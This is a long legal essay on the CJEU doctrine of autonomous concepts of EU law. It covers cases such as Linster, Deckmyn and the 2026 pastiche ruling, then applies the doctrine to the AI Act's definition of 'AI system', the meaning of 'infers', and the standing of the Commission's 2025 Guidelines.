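# Autonomous concepts of EU law and the definitions in the AI Act

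## When does a term in EU legislation have a meaning independent of national law?

An autonomous concept of EU law is a term in EU legislation whose meaning EU law fixes for all 27 Member States, whatever the same word means in their national law. Examples are "parody" in copyright law and "made public", as applied to information about a company, in the rules on insider dealing. The doctrine matters when a national court has to apply an EU term that its own law may use differently or has never defined.

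EU legislation consists mostly of regulations and directives. A regulation applies directly in every Member State, so national parliaments don't need to enact it again. A directive sets a result and leaves each Member State to write the national rules that achieve it. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is a regulation that sets common rules for developing, selling and using artificial intelligence in the Union. It bans some practices and imposes heavier duties where the risks are higher. Many of its rules apply only to something that meets its definition of an "AI system", so the Act's reach depends on how courts read that definition.

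Rösler (2012) notes in *Interpretation of EU Law* that neither the EU treaties nor EU legislation contain general rules of interpretation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has developed them case by case. Many of those cases are requests for a preliminary ruling under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A national court finds that a dispute depends on an EU provision of uncertain meaning, suspends the case and sends its questions to the CJEU. The parties, the Member States' governments and the European Commission (the EU's executive) can submit arguments. Often an Advocate General, a member of the CJEU who advises the judges, first gives a non-binding opinion. The CJEU then answers the questions, and the national court decides the dispute. The answer also binds other national courts that face a similar issue, according to a note in the CJEU's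 press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-590/23* (2026).

Any national court may ask the CJEU how to interpret a term in EU legislation. A court whose decisions nobody can appeal must ask, subject to the exceptions in *C.I.L.F.I.T. v Ministry of Health* (1982), or CILFIT. Such a court need not refer a question that cannot affect the outcome, that the CJEU has already answered, or whose answer leaves no scope for reasonable doubt. Before deciding that an answer is that clear, the national judges must be convinced that the courts of other Member States and the CJEU would find it equally obvious. These rules are meant to prevent national case law on the same EU text from diverging.

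### The rule in Linster

The usual citation for the doctrine is paragraph 43 of the CJEU's *Grand Duchy of Luxemburg v Berthe Linster, Aloyse Linster and Yvonne Linster* (2000). Luxembourg wanted to expropriate the Linsters' land for a motorway link to the German road network. An EU directive required an environmental assessment for motorways but exempted projects whose details had been settled by "a specific act of national legislation". The national court needed to know what that phrase covered.

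If a provision of EU law does not expressly refer to national law to determine a term's meaning and scope, courts must normally give the term an autonomous and uniform interpretation throughout the Union, taking account of the provision's context and the purpose of the legislation.

The CJEU gave two overlapping but distinct reasons, the need for uniform application and the principle of equality. Without uniform application, one text would become a different law in each Member State. Equality concerns the people affected. Two people in the same situation under the same EU provision should not have different rights because they live in different Member States.

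A provision that mentions national law displaces the EU meaning of a term only if it leaves the term's meaning to national law. The exempting phrase in Linster expressly mentions national legislation, but the CJEU did not let Luxembourg decide what counted as a specific act of such legislation. Under the EU test the Court set, a measure that a parliament adopts after public debate qualifies only if the legislative process achieved the directive's objectives and the parliament had information equivalent to what a developer would have given an ordinary planning authority.

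The word "normally" allows exceptions to the rule even where the text makes no express reference to national law, but the formula does not list them.

The wording is older than Linster. When the CJEU restated it in Padawan, a 2010 copyright case, it cited both Linster and paragraph 11 of an earlier judgment, Ekro (327/82), decided on 18 January 1984. The CJEU recorded in Ekro that an exporter and the board responsible for EU export refunds disagreed over the meaning of "thin flank", a cut of beef, and over whether a piece of brisket with some thin flank attached qualified for a refund. The doctrine has since extended to EU criminal law, where *Autonomous concepts, diversity management and mutual trust* counts among its examples detention, trials in absentia and the "judicial authority" that may issue a European arrest warrant.

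The doctrine of autonomous concepts concerns individual terms. It is separate from the "autonomy of the EU legal order", a constitutional principle about the independence of EU law as a whole. According to *Of Snowballs and Yoyos*, that principle today mostly concerns EU law's relation to international law.

### How the CJEU gives a term its content

The CJEU interprets an autonomous term without relying on national law. If the legislation defines the term, the CJEU starts from that definition, although the words of the definition may themselves need interpreting. If it does not, the CJEU starts from the term's usual meaning in everyday language and reads it in light of its context and the purpose of the rules.

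A term's context is the neighbouring provisions and the rest of the act. To determine the act's purpose, the CJEU draws on the recitals, the numbered paragraphs in the preamble that explain the provisions but are not binding. Drafting history counts for less, according to Rösler because the records are often complex and only partly public, and because much EU legislation is a compromise. The CJEU also refuses to consider minutes of the Commission, the Council or the Parliament whose content is not reflected in the legislation. It seldom refers to national laws in its judgments, though Advocates General compare them more often. In Rösler's account, the CJEU looks above all for the reading that gives EU law practical effect.

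EU legislation now exists in 24 languages, up from seven at the time of CILFIT, and all the language versions are equally authentic. The CJEU therefore held in paragraphs 17 to 20 of CILFIT that interpreting a provision involves comparing them, so a national judge cannot rely on the domestic version alone. Where the versions diverge, none of them prevails automatically, and the CJEU looks to the purpose and general scheme of the rules. Even where the versions agree, EU law has its own terminology, and a legal concept does not necessarily mean the same in EU law as in national law. CILFIT adds that courts must read each provision in the light of EU law as a whole, its objectives, and its state of evolution on the date when they apply it.

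The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber)* (2026), which decided case C-67/25 on 2 July 2026, applies these methods to the word "operators". EU sanctions against Russia forbid operators to broadcast content from listed outlets, including RT Germany. Three people in Germany faced prosecution over RT videos on a blog that was free to read and funded by donations, which came to about €60,000 in sixteen months. The question was whether they were operators, a term that the sanctions regulation did not define, either itself or by reference to national law. In everyday language, an operator is someone who runs equipment or is responsible for technical operations, which does not require a business. Most language versions, of which the judges named thirteen, used the word without the adjective "economic". The context supported this reading, since another article of the regulation says "economic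 operators" in most versions. German, the language of the case, is missing from the judges' list for that other article, so a reader of the German text alone might not have noticed the contrast. The purpose also supported it, since the recitals describe a defence against propaganda, and a rule limited to profit-making sites would have left donation-funded ones free to spread it.

The three could therefore be operators, although a Commission FAQ had described the ban as covering commercial or professional activity. The CJEU did not use the label "autonomous concept" here, but its reasoning was the same. The consequences were serious, because the EU term "operator" determines who can commit an offence punishable by prison under German law.

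### Parody and pastiche

The CJEU's *Deckmyn and Vrijheidsfonds* (2014) concerned a calendar that Johan Deckmyn, a member of the Flemish far-right party Vlaams Belang, handed out at the city of Ghent's New Year reception in January 2011. Its cover imitated that of a 1961 *Suske en Wiske* comic book, on which a character in a white tunic throws coins to people trying to pick them up. In the calendar, the mayor of Ghent replaced that character, and the people gathering the coins wore veils or were people of colour. The heirs of the comic's author sued for copyright infringement and won at first instance. On appeal, Deckmyn and Vrijheidsfonds, an association that supports the party financially, argued that the drawing was a parody.

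The EU's 2001 copyright directive allows Member States to make an exception for "caricature, parody or pastiche", but does not oblige them to. Belgium had made one, but its statute gave no criteria for parody beyond "observing fair practice". The heirs argued that a parody must have a critical purpose, show originality, be humorous, ridicule the original work itself and borrow no more from it than necessary. The Brussels court of appeal first asked the CJEU whether parody was an autonomous concept. It then asked about a somewhat different list of criteria, namely whether a parody must have an original character of its own, be such that nobody could reasonably attribute it to the original author, be humorous or mocking, whatever its target, and name its source.

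The CJEU held that "parody" is an autonomous concept because the provision contains no reference to national law. The exception was optional, however, and if Belgium could have omitted it altogether, it was unclear why Belgium could not adopt a narrow version. The CJEU answered that letting each state set the limits of the exception for itself would be incompatible with the directive's aim of harmonisation. Member States can therefore decide whether to have the exception, but cannot decide what "parody" means.

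The CJEU based the content of the concept on everyday language and found two essential characteristics. A parody must "evoke an existing work, while being noticeably different from it", and it must be an expression of humour or mockery. The court rejected the rest of the Brussels list because neither everyday meaning nor the directive's wording supported it. It accepted that courts interpret exceptions to authors' rights strictly, but held that this principle did not justify adding conditions with no basis in the text, and that the exception had to remain effective. Jozwiak, in *No laughing matter*, was not wholly persuaded. The Advocate General had treated originality as indispensable, and Jozwiak found it hard to imagine a parody without any.

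The Brussels court still had the harder task of judging, in all the circumstances, whether applying the exception struck a fair balance between the heirs' interests and Deckmyn's freedom of expression. As guidance, the CJEU said that if the drawing conveyed a discriminatory message, the heirs had in principle a legitimate interest in keeping the comic from being associated with it. Jozwiak objected that this left the criteria unexplained, including whether rightholders can stop any parody that gives offence and who has to be offended.

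Twelve years later, on 14 April 2026, the CJEU's Grand Chamber, which hears important cases, ruled on the meaning of "pastiche", the word next to parody in the same provision. Two members of the band Kraftwerk had sued over the use of a loop of about two seconds from their 1977 track "Metall auf Metall" in the song "Nur mir", and a German court asked whether such sampling could be pastiche. García Vidal (2026) sets out the Court's reasoning in *Use as pastiche of another person's work or rendition protected by copyright*. The directive made no reference to national law, so pastiche was an autonomous concept. The word's everyday meaning gave little guidance this time, because people rarely use it and apply it to different things, from hidden imitation to open tribute. The context was more helpful, because the legislature had listed three kinds of use and each had to have its own role. Pastiche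 therefore could not require humour, which would make it parody again, and could not cover every noticeably different work that evokes another. The Court also excluded concealed copying, because the provision's purpose is to balance copyright and artistic freedom.

The CJEU held that a pastiche uses characteristic elements of existing works to enter into a recognisable "artistic or creative dialogue" with them, according to the operative part reproduced in the EU Fundamental Rights Agency's *CJEU Case C-590/23 / Judgment* (2026). Sampling can qualify as pastiche. Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue* objects that humorous engagement is one of the permitted forms of dialogue, so every parody now seems to be a pastiche too, and the CJEU may have created the redundancy it set out to avoid.

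### Where the doctrine stops

When EU legislation expressly refers to national law for the meaning of a term, national law determines that meaning, though not always completely. For instance, the EU framework agreement on part-time work protects people with an employment contract or relationship as national law, collective agreements or practice define it. In O'Brien (C-393/10, 2012), which concerned a British part-time judge's claim to a pension, the CJEU accepted that the United Kingdom could define the term, provided that it did not exclude judges arbitrarily.

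Some concepts are only partly autonomous. Rösler gives the example of the directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts. In Freiburger Kommunalbauten (2004), the CJEU held that it interprets the general criteria for unfairness, while national courts assess the particular term, since the term's advantages and disadvantages may depend on national law. In Océano Grupo (2000), however, the CJEU had itself found a jurisdiction clause unfair because the clause undermined judicial protection whatever the type of contract. Rösler thinks the boundary between interpreting the criteria and assessing a particular term remains unclear.

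A uniform meaning does not guarantee uniform results. In principle, the CJEU interprets EU law and national courts apply it, but Krommendijk writes in *Between Interpretation and Application of EU Law* that commentators often complain that the CJEU also applies it. A later case involving Vrijheidsfonds, the association from the parody case, illustrates this. In 2022 Vlaams Belang presented its asylum policy as the "IKEA-PLAN", using IKEA's trade marks, and Vrijheidsfonds argued that political expression gave the party "due cause" to use them. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-298/23* (2026), the court found that the legislation did not make "due cause" clear, and told the Belgian court to weigh property against freedom of expression. It added that the party's use did not appear to take precedence, though that was for the Belgian court to verify.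 This came closer to deciding the case than the guidance that the comic's heirs received in 2014. The CJEU has left more open on pastiche, where Wolters Kluwer expects much to depend on how broadly national courts read "dialogue".

### Is the choice between EU and national meaning predictable?

Critics complain that it is hard to know in advance when the CJEU will impose an EU meaning and when it will defer to national law. The ACELG blog's *Autonomous EU law concepts or deference to national law* (2015) uses the phrase "unsteady ground" in its subtitle. Rösler had already described the CJEU as moving between pursuing practical effect and exercising judicial restraint, with decisions "often hard to predict". One reason he gives is that leaving more to national courts keeps the caseload down.

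Two judgments of 16 April 2026, both summarised in the CJEU's *Monthly Case Law Digest April 2026* (2026), illustrate the critics' point. In Brännelius (C-229/24), two shareholders of a Swedish bus company learned from one of its officers that the company had lost a public tender, and sold shares before the company announced the news. Swedish law gave the public access to the tender decision on request. The CJEU held that "made public" was an autonomous concept that required the information to reach an unlimited circle of people simultaneously and without discrimination, and that access on request did not satisfy it.

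In Danané (C-50/24 to C-56/24), Belgium had detained asylum seekers who arrived at Brussels Airport. The detention centres were not physically at the border, but Belgian law treated them as if they were, and after four weeks treated them as inside the territory. An EU directive permits a special procedure for applications made "at the border", and the CJEU accepted that this procedure could cover people in those centres. Belgian law could therefore, in effect, change what counted as the border under the directive, although Swedish law could not make information public for EU purposes.

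The best reply is that the CJEU did not defer to national law in Danané. It interpreted the asylum directive by wording, context and purpose, as usual, and concluded that nothing in it required detention at the physical border. The directive is meant to let states screen applicants before formally admitting them, and the building's location matters little for that purpose. Insider-dealing rules, by contrast, are meant to put investors on an equal footing, so a national rule that let some people get information earlier than others would defeat them. On this view, national law counts to the extent that the EU provision, properly interpreted, leaves room for it.

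That explains these two cases well enough, but it is less help in predicting the next one, because how much room a provision leaves Member States is usually the point in dispute, and the CJEU's signals have varied. The border procedure is optional for Member States, but so was the parody exception, and that gave Belgium no say over what "parody" means. In 2014 the CJEU said that courts must interpret the copyright exceptions strictly, and in 2026 it said that they must not interpret "pastiche" strictly, although "parody" and "pastiche" appear in the same line of the same directive. The risk of a surprise is probably lowest where a regulation defines its own term without referring to national law, since the argument is then about what the words of the definition mean.

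## How does the doctrine bear on the definition of "AI system"?

Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines "AI system" without referring to national law, so no Member State can narrow or widen the definition. Ukrow, in *Verordnung der EU über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI-VO)*, a German commentary on the Act, reaches the same conclusion from the Member States' duty of loyalty to the Union, which forbids national rules that would weaken the practical effect of the Act's definitions. Some Member States, including the Netherlands, have published their own guidance on the definition, as Villalobos-Quesada notes in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, but this guidance can only explain the definition, not change it.

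The Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the EU, has a convention on AI that defines "AI system" in almost the same words as the AI Act. According to the convention's explanatory report, which Ukrow summarises, countries that join may specify the definition further in domestic law as long as they do not restrict its scope. The AI Act gives Member States no such permission.

The Act defines "AI system" but not the words in that definition, such as "autonomy" and "infers". National law cannot supply their meaning, so they need their own EU meaning. Other EU legislation may not help either. Ukrow argues, for example, that the EU's machinery rules, which treat a "machine" as an assembly of linked parts with mechanical functions, are no guide to what "machine-based" means in the AI Act.

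### The seven elements

The Commission's 2025 Guidelines divide the definition into seven elements, and commentators have mostly adopted the division. An AI system:

1. is "a machine-based system", which means that it runs on machines;
2. is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy";
3. "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", for instance by continuing to learn in use;
4. has "explicit or implicit objectives", so either kind is enough;
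5. "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs";
6. produces outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions";
7. produces outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments".

Most of these elements exclude very little. Villalobos-Quesada observes that a tax calculator or a spell checker built on hand-written rules could meet the first, fourth, sixth and seventh.

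The definition requires little autonomy. Recital 12 requires "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" but sets no minimum. Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna, and three co-authors think that "varying levels" include zero. Ukrow thinks this goes too far because the recital requires some independence, but he too doubts that the criterion does much to distinguish AI systems from other software. Even an ordinary program does its calculations without help once a user has pressed a button.

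The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional in the English text. The German text is less clear because, as Ukrow explains, "anpassungsfähig sein kann" could suggest that a system must at least be capable of adapting. The rest of the Act resolves the doubt. Article 43(4) has a special rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they reach the market, which implies that others do not. Developers also usually freeze machine-learning models before release, so compulsory adaptiveness would exclude most of the systems the Act is meant to cover.

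The remaining element is the ability to infer, which Ukrow calls an indispensable requirement that separates AI systems from simpler traditional software. Villalobos-Quesada also counts it among the strongest limits in the definition, but its importance does not settle what "infer" means.

### What is it to "infer how to generate outputs"?

In everyday language, to infer is to reach a conclusion from evidence. Specialists use the word in narrower or wider senses. In statistics, inference means using a sample to estimate something about a population. In machine learning, it usually means using a trained model to produce an output from new input. ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terminology, defines inference as "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises", where a premise can be a fact, a rule, a model, a feature or raw data. That definition covers even a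 program that applies one rule to one fact.

In *The AI system Definition under the AI Act, a New Nomen Rosae?*, Rossi, Gennari and colleagues brought lawyers and bioengineers together to compare legal and engineering usage. They warn that the definition risks covering too much, since most if not all control algorithms rest on inference. But if "infers" covered all software, it would add nothing to the definition. In the pastiche case, the CJEU assumed that each word in the copyright exception had its own role, and the same reasoning suggests that "infers" must exclude some software.

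Villalobos-Quesada's test case shows how much depends on the choice of meaning. SPIDeRR is a system, not yet in use, that estimates from an online questionnaire how likely a person is to have certain rheumatic diseases. It uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method whose formula is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

In this formula, p is the probability of disease, each x is an answer (for example, 1 for morning stiffness and 0 for none), and each b is a weight. During development, researchers chose the questions and a computer calculated the weights that best fitted earlier data. The weights then stay fixed. When someone uses the program, it applies the formula to their answers, which a person could also do by hand.

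A statistician would say the inference took place during SPIDeRR's development, while a machine-learning engineer would say it happens whenever somebody completes the questionnaire. Villalobos-Quesada finds inference during development and very little during use, and concludes that neither the Act nor the Guidelines settle whether SPIDeRR is an AI system.

The wording seems to suggest that inference happens when the system is used. The system must infer from "the input it receives", and Article 3(33) defines input data as the data on the basis of which a system produces an output, while Article 3(29) defines training data separately. But a chatbot with fixed weights also puts its input through a fixed formula, though a vastly longer one. If running a fixed formula never counted as inference, the chatbot would not infer either, which cannot be right because the Act has rules on AI-generated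 text and images. So either running a learned formula counts as inference, or the learning that produced it does. On both views SPIDeRR has a strong claim to be an AI system, because the definition sets no minimum level of complexity.

### The language versions

In the English text of recital 12, the capability of AI systems to "infer" includes the capability to "derive" models from data. The German text uses *ableiten* for both verbs, and for "infers" in Article 3(1). An English reader might therefore argue that deriving a model is different from inferring, a distinction that the German wording does not suggest.

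Article 3(1) uses *infiere* in Spanish but *déduit* in French, although the French recital refers to a *capacité d'inférence*. In the strict sense, deduction draws conclusions that must follow from their premises. Read that way, the French definition would cover systems of logical rules but exclude machine learning, which generalises from examples. Recital 12 rules out that reading, because it names machine learning first among the techniques that enable inference. The wording also varies in German, where the translation of the OECD definition, on which the EU's wording was modelled, uses *schließen* and the Act uses a different verb.

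Comparing the language versions rules out arguments that depend on a single verb, but it does not show how much inference is enough to meet the definition. Small differences in wording can also have no effect on meaning. The German text renders "machine-based" as *maschinengestützt* in the definition and *maschinenbasiert* in the recital, and CMS's *„KI-Systeme“ i.S.d. KI-Verordnung* assumes that the legislature meant the same by both.

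### Recital 12

Recital 12 calls the capability to infer a key characteristic of AI systems and gives it two senses. The first is "the process of obtaining the outputs", which mostly happens in use, and the second is a capability "to derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data", which mostly belongs to development. The recital joins them with "and", which leaves it unclear whether a system needs both. If the first were enough, almost every program would qualify, since every program obtains its outputs somehow. But always requiring the second would probably exclude older expert systems, which learn nothing from data, even though the recital expressly includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches".

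Ukrow reads the word "how" in the definition to mean that a system must derive the way to its outputs as well as the outputs themselves. A model that learned its weights from data meets this test. So does an expert system for medical diagnosis, at least if its program works out which of the rules supplied by doctors apply to a patient and feeds the conclusion of one rule into the next. A tax calculator does not meet it, because its programmers fixed every step.

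This reading also helps interpret the recital's exclusion of systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Taken literally, the exclusion would also cover many expert systems, since people wrote all their rules. Rossi and colleagues suggest that rules may serve as premises, but that a system operating only on expert-defined rules is outside the definition. This distinction is still hard to apply to an expert system whose knowledge consists entirely of such rules. It seems better to distinguish rules that state knowledge from rules that dictate each operation.

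Other cases are easier to classify. Rossi and colleagues studied robotic knees and ankles for people who have lost a leg. In their view, an algorithm that detects contact with the ground when a signal passes a threshold set by the user is outside the definition. But a classifier trained on recordings of several people to recognise different kinds of movement, which the same artificial leg could also contain, illustrates the recital's second sense of inference.

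Recital 12 is not binding, so it cannot exclude anything that Article 3(1) clearly includes. It can only support a meaning that "infers" can have. One such meaning is "works out how to produce an output", which fits the article's text better than a general exemption for simple software would.

### Does the Act's purpose favour a broad reading?

The Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, to improve the internal market and to support innovation. The aim of protection favours a broad definition of "AI system". CMS's *"AI systems" within the meaning of the AI Act* defends a broad definition because the Act later sorts systems by risk, so a rudimentary system that poses little risk faces only minimal requirements. Wendehorst (2024), in *Die neue KI-Verordnung der EU*, likewise writes that most AI systems belong to no specially regulated class and that the Act contains almost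 no binding rules for them.

This argument works well for a spam filter, but it is less reassuring for the makers of a simple statistical tool in a sensitive field, where the classification can bring heavy duties. Villalobos-Quesada warns that uncertainty already encourages people to treat simple statistical systems as AI, and cites a Dutch NGO's advice to "err on the side of caution".

Recital 12 adds aims specific to the definition, including legal certainty and enough flexibility for new technology, which are in tension. Ukrow supports a broad reading because the Act is technologically neutral, but he thinks legal certainty is possible only if courts stay close to the recital's explanations. A purposive reading therefore supports including doubtful cases, especially those that can harm people, but it does not justify ignoring the recital's distinction between AI and simpler software.

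### From a list of techniques to the OECD's wording

The Commission's 2021 proposal covered software developed with any technique listed in an annex. The list had three groups:

- machine learning;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

Industry objected to the breadth of this definition. The Council's version required a system to infer how to achieve objectives, using techniques from the first two groups. The Parliament's version listed no techniques and borrowed heavily from the OECD. It did not require inference, so a system could qualify by generating outputs. The final text also has no list, but it requires inference and, unlike the three earlier versions, mentions adaptiveness.

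Two arguments follow from this history. First, the legislature had a version of the definition without inference and chose one that includes it, which supports reading the word as a real limit. The second argument is more contentious. The third group, which covered statistical approaches, is gone, and recital 12 names only machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. Someone seeking to exclude logistic regression could therefore argue that the legislature dropped statistics on purpose.

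The Act's protective purpose favours including a statistical tool that helps to diagnose disease, which conflicts with the argument from drafting history. The historical argument is weaker. Under the recital, the techniques "include" the two groups, so the list is open. Logistic regression is also often classed as machine learning, which would place it in the first group. The CJEU also gives drafting history little weight.

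### What weight does the OECD definition have?

The OECD's 2019 definition referred to human-defined objectives and did not mention inference. The OECD revised it in November 2023, shortly before the EU institutions agreed on the Act. Under the new definition, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs, for explicit or implicit objectives. A 2024 OECD memorandum explains that inference generally means producing an output from an input, typically after deployment, but adds that the phrase about inferring how to generate outputs "should be understood as also referring to the build phase". This agrees with recital 12 and supports counting what happens during development.

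The doctrine does not prevent the CJEU from consulting an international text. Ukrow gives the OECD definition guiding weight for two reasons. Under Recital 12, the definition should be closely aligned with the work of international organisations on AI, and courts should interpret EU law in a way that is friendly to international law. The first reason is stronger, because an OECD recommendation is not a binding treaty.

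Even so, the OECD text can only help to show what the EU legislature meant. Recital 12's sentence on alignment does not name the OECD, and other organisations define AI differently. UNESCO, for instance, describes systems that process information in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour. Where the OECD's wording differs from the Act's, the Act prevails, and a future OECD revision could not amend it.

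The AI Act also inherited the problems of the OECD definition it borrowed. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents as well as the academic literature, and found that most regulatory and standards definitions derive from the OECD's work, which had become more ambiguous over successive versions. The OECD material is therefore useful to the CJEU on particular points, such as the build phase, but it does not provide a clear meaning that the Court could adopt.

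### Wendehorst's three factors

Wendehorst writes that almost everything in the definition is unclear. The summary of her article with the AI expert Bernhard Nessler, in the University of Vienna's *The definition of „AI system” under the new AI-Act* (2024), goes as far as calling a meaningful distinction from similar systems almost impossible. She and her co-authors therefore propose to look at three factors:

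- the role of data or expert experience in building and maintaining the system;
- how much the system optimises or searches for a goal while in use;
- how much discretion the task leaves, because nobody has formally defined the right answer.

The second factor draws on the distinction between forward and backward computation. A system computes forwards when it calculates f(x) from a given input x, and backwards when it searches for an x that meets a goal, such as maximising f(x). SPIDeRR computes forwards, so it scores low on this factor. It scores high on the first, because its weights come from data, and fairly high on the third, because doctors can disagree about a diagnosis. A tax calculator scores low on all three.

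The approach gives sensible results at the extremes and has some support in the text. The first factor corresponds to the recital's references to data and encoded knowledge, and the second to the "objectives" in Article 3(1). Ukrow connects the third with the listed outputs, since different people would produce different predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. But the factors are matters of degree, and SPIDeRR shows that they can conflict. A court would still have to decide how much of each is enough, and Article 3(1) provides no scale for that. The factors are more convincing as a guide to applying "infers" than as a replacement for it.

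### COMPAS and "limited controllability"

Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI systems?*, start from the harm that software can do. One of their examples is COMPAS, a tool used in the United States to assess how likely a defendant is to reoffend, which they use to show that technically simple software can still have high-risk outcomes. The definition matters a great deal here because the Act prohibits AI systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The prohibition would not apply to a tool of this kind if it were not an AI system.

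They also worry about regulatory arbitrage, especially where rule-based systems contain the results of statistical or machine-learning methods. Suppose that a company trains a model on court records, rounds its weights into a table of points and has a programmer type the table into a program that only adds up points. The word "solely" in recital 12 probably closes this loophole, because the rules were not defined by people alone if data determined the points. If experts instead chose every point by their own judgment, the tool would probably fall outside the definition, although a wrong score could do a defendant just as much harm.

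Meinel and colleagues propose shifting the focus from technical complexity to "limited controllability", which they consider a more workable indicator of an AI system. This fits the Act's protective purpose, and courts could perhaps link it to autonomy, the element of the definition that concerns independence from humans. However, it probably would not cover the experts' table. The makers of a short list of points can control it easily, even if the defendant cannot, so the outcome depends largely on whose control counts.

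The proposal also has less support in the text than Wendehorst's factors. Neither Article 3(1) nor recital 12 mentions controllability, and in the parody case the CJEU refused to add conditions that neither everyday meaning nor the directive's wording supported. Meinel and colleagues make a good case for the legislature to reconsider the definition, but the CJEU could not easily reach their test by interpretation alone.

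## Do the Commission's 2025 guidelines fit the definition, and whom do they bind?

Article 96(1)(f) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on applying the definition of an AI system. It did so in the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), or the 2025 Guidelines. The Commission approved a draft, C(2025) 924, on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, and issued the final text, C(2025) 5053, on 29 July. The 64 numbered paragraphs and the footnotes are the same in both, so criticism of the February draft applies equally to the July text.

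When the European Commission released the draft, it said in *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025) that the Guidelines are designed to evolve with practical experience. Under Article 96(2), it must update them when it considers that necessary. The 2026 amendments to the Act left point (f) of Article 96 unchanged, but they require the Commission to involve the European Artificial Intelligence Board, whose members represent the Member States, when it issues guidelines. The Commission had already consulted the Board on the 2025 text.

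### Whom do the Guidelines bind?

Under paragraph 7, the Guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Such texts, known as soft law, can still have some legal effect, and two CJEU judgments help to show how much.

In *Salvatore Grimaldi v Fonds des maladies professionnelles* (1989), a Brussels labour tribunal asked the CJEU about two Commission recommendations on occupational diseases. The CJEU held that recommendations cannot create rights that individuals can rely on in court. But national courts must take them into consideration, particularly where the recommendations help to interpret national measures that implement them, or where they are meant to supplement binding EU provisions. The Guidelines are a communication, not a formal recommendation, so *Grimaldi* applies only by analogy. The analogy is close, though, because the Guidelines explain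 a binding provision and the Act requires them.

The Guidelines' length and detail do not make them binding. According to *EU Recommendations and Judicial Review*, a case note on Belgium v Commission, the EU's General Court considered a recommendation on online gambling that set out detailed principles and was published in the part of the Official Journal used for legislation. Neither fact affected whether it was binding.

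The second judgment, *Tadej Kotnik and Others v Državni zbor Republike Slovenije* (2016), arose from Slovenia's rescue of its banks in 2013. State aid to banks needs the Commission's approval, and the Commission had announced in a communication that shareholders and lower-ranking creditors would normally have to bear losses first. The CJEU held that the communication limited only the Commission's own discretion and did not bind the Member States. The Commission could not, as a rule, depart from its published criteria without risking a breach of equal treatment or legitimate expectations, but a Member State could still propose aid that did not meet them.

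The reasoning in Kotnik applies only partly to the AI Act. The treaty gives the Commission wide discretion to assess state aid, which the Commission can limit through guidelines, but it has no such discretion over the meaning of "AI system". Where the Commission enforces the Act itself, the Guidelines may oblige it to treat like cases alike, but they cannot make a mistaken reading of Article 3(1) correct.

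A company can therefore cite the Guidelines as support for its reading of the definition, but they do not protect it if that reading is wrong. In Kotnik, the CJEU repeated that legitimate expectations require precise, unconditional and consistent assurances. The Guidelines hardly provide those, since paragraph 62 rules out any automatic determination of what counts as an AI system. Relying on the Guidelines in good faith might still reduce a fine, because authorities must consider whether an infringement was intentional or negligent.

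A national authority may depart from the Guidelines if it can justify its own reading from Article 3(1). A court should consider them but interpret the Act for itself, and refer the question to the CJEU if it is in doubt. A court of last instance can hardly treat an answer as obvious just because the Commission published it. The CJEU is also free to disagree with the Commission, and in July 2026 it read "operators" more widely than a Commission FAQ had.

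Even so, the Guidelines can make practice more uniform. Supervisors can adopt the Commission's criteria more easily than they can write their own, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists the Guidelines among the guidance for applying the Act. Companies that expect supervisors to use these criteria will organise their own assessments in the same way. But people who use the same criteria can still reach different conclusions. *How to Define an AI System under the AI Act* (Bellon, Capel and colleagues, 2025), written for a European confederation of data protection organisations, adopts the Commission's seven elements. Its conclusion then counts "statistical methods" among the techniques behind AI systems, although the Commission excludes several kinds of statistical software.

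### Inference in the building phase

The Guidelines' main addition to the definition is a life cycle with two phases, building and use. Article 3(1) does not mention phases, and the Commission cites the OECD's 2024 memorandum for them. According to paragraph 10 of the Guidelines, the seven elements of the definition need not all be present in both phases.

In paragraphs 28 to 31, the Commission applies this scheme to recital 12's two senses of inference and concludes that the phrase "infers, how to generate outputs" refers to the building phase. This conclusion goes slightly further than the OECD's wording, "also referring to the build phase". It also fits poorly with paragraph 15, where the Commission equates a system's capacity to infer with its capacity to generate outputs.

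Under the two-phase view, SPIDeRR, the rheumatic disease questionnaire, can meet the definition even if its weights are fixed. Villalobos-Quesada notes that one could argue that a system's characteristics after release should count for more, because the Act regulates systems that people sell or use. But that would again cast doubt on whether chatbots with fixed weights are AI systems, so the Commission's reading is sound on this point.

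### The four excluded groups

In paragraph 41, the Commission accepts that some systems can infer "in a narrow manner" but says they may fall outside the definition because they have little capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously. It describes four groups, with examples:

- **Systems for improving mathematical optimisation**, such as a satellite network that uses machine learning to predict traffic and allocate bandwidth.
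- **Basic data processing**, such as a database search for all customers who bought a certain product last month.
- **Classical heuristics**, such as a chess program that looks ahead with the minimax algorithm, which assumes that each side will choose its best move.
- **Simple prediction systems**, such as a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.

The database search is an easy case, since people wrote every rule it follows. The other groups need more justification.

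The best defence starts from recital 12, which distinguishes AI systems from "simpler traditional software systems or programming approaches" and separately excludes systems based solely on human-defined rules. If the first phrase excludes anything that the second exclusion does not, some software can be too simple and traditional to count even though people did not write all its rules. A method's long use is evidence that it is traditional, and its modest performance is evidence that it is simple. The Commission also calls long use only "an indication", and in paragraph 6 it warns against applying the definition mechanically. Besides, few people would want the Act to cover a program that averages seven temperatures.

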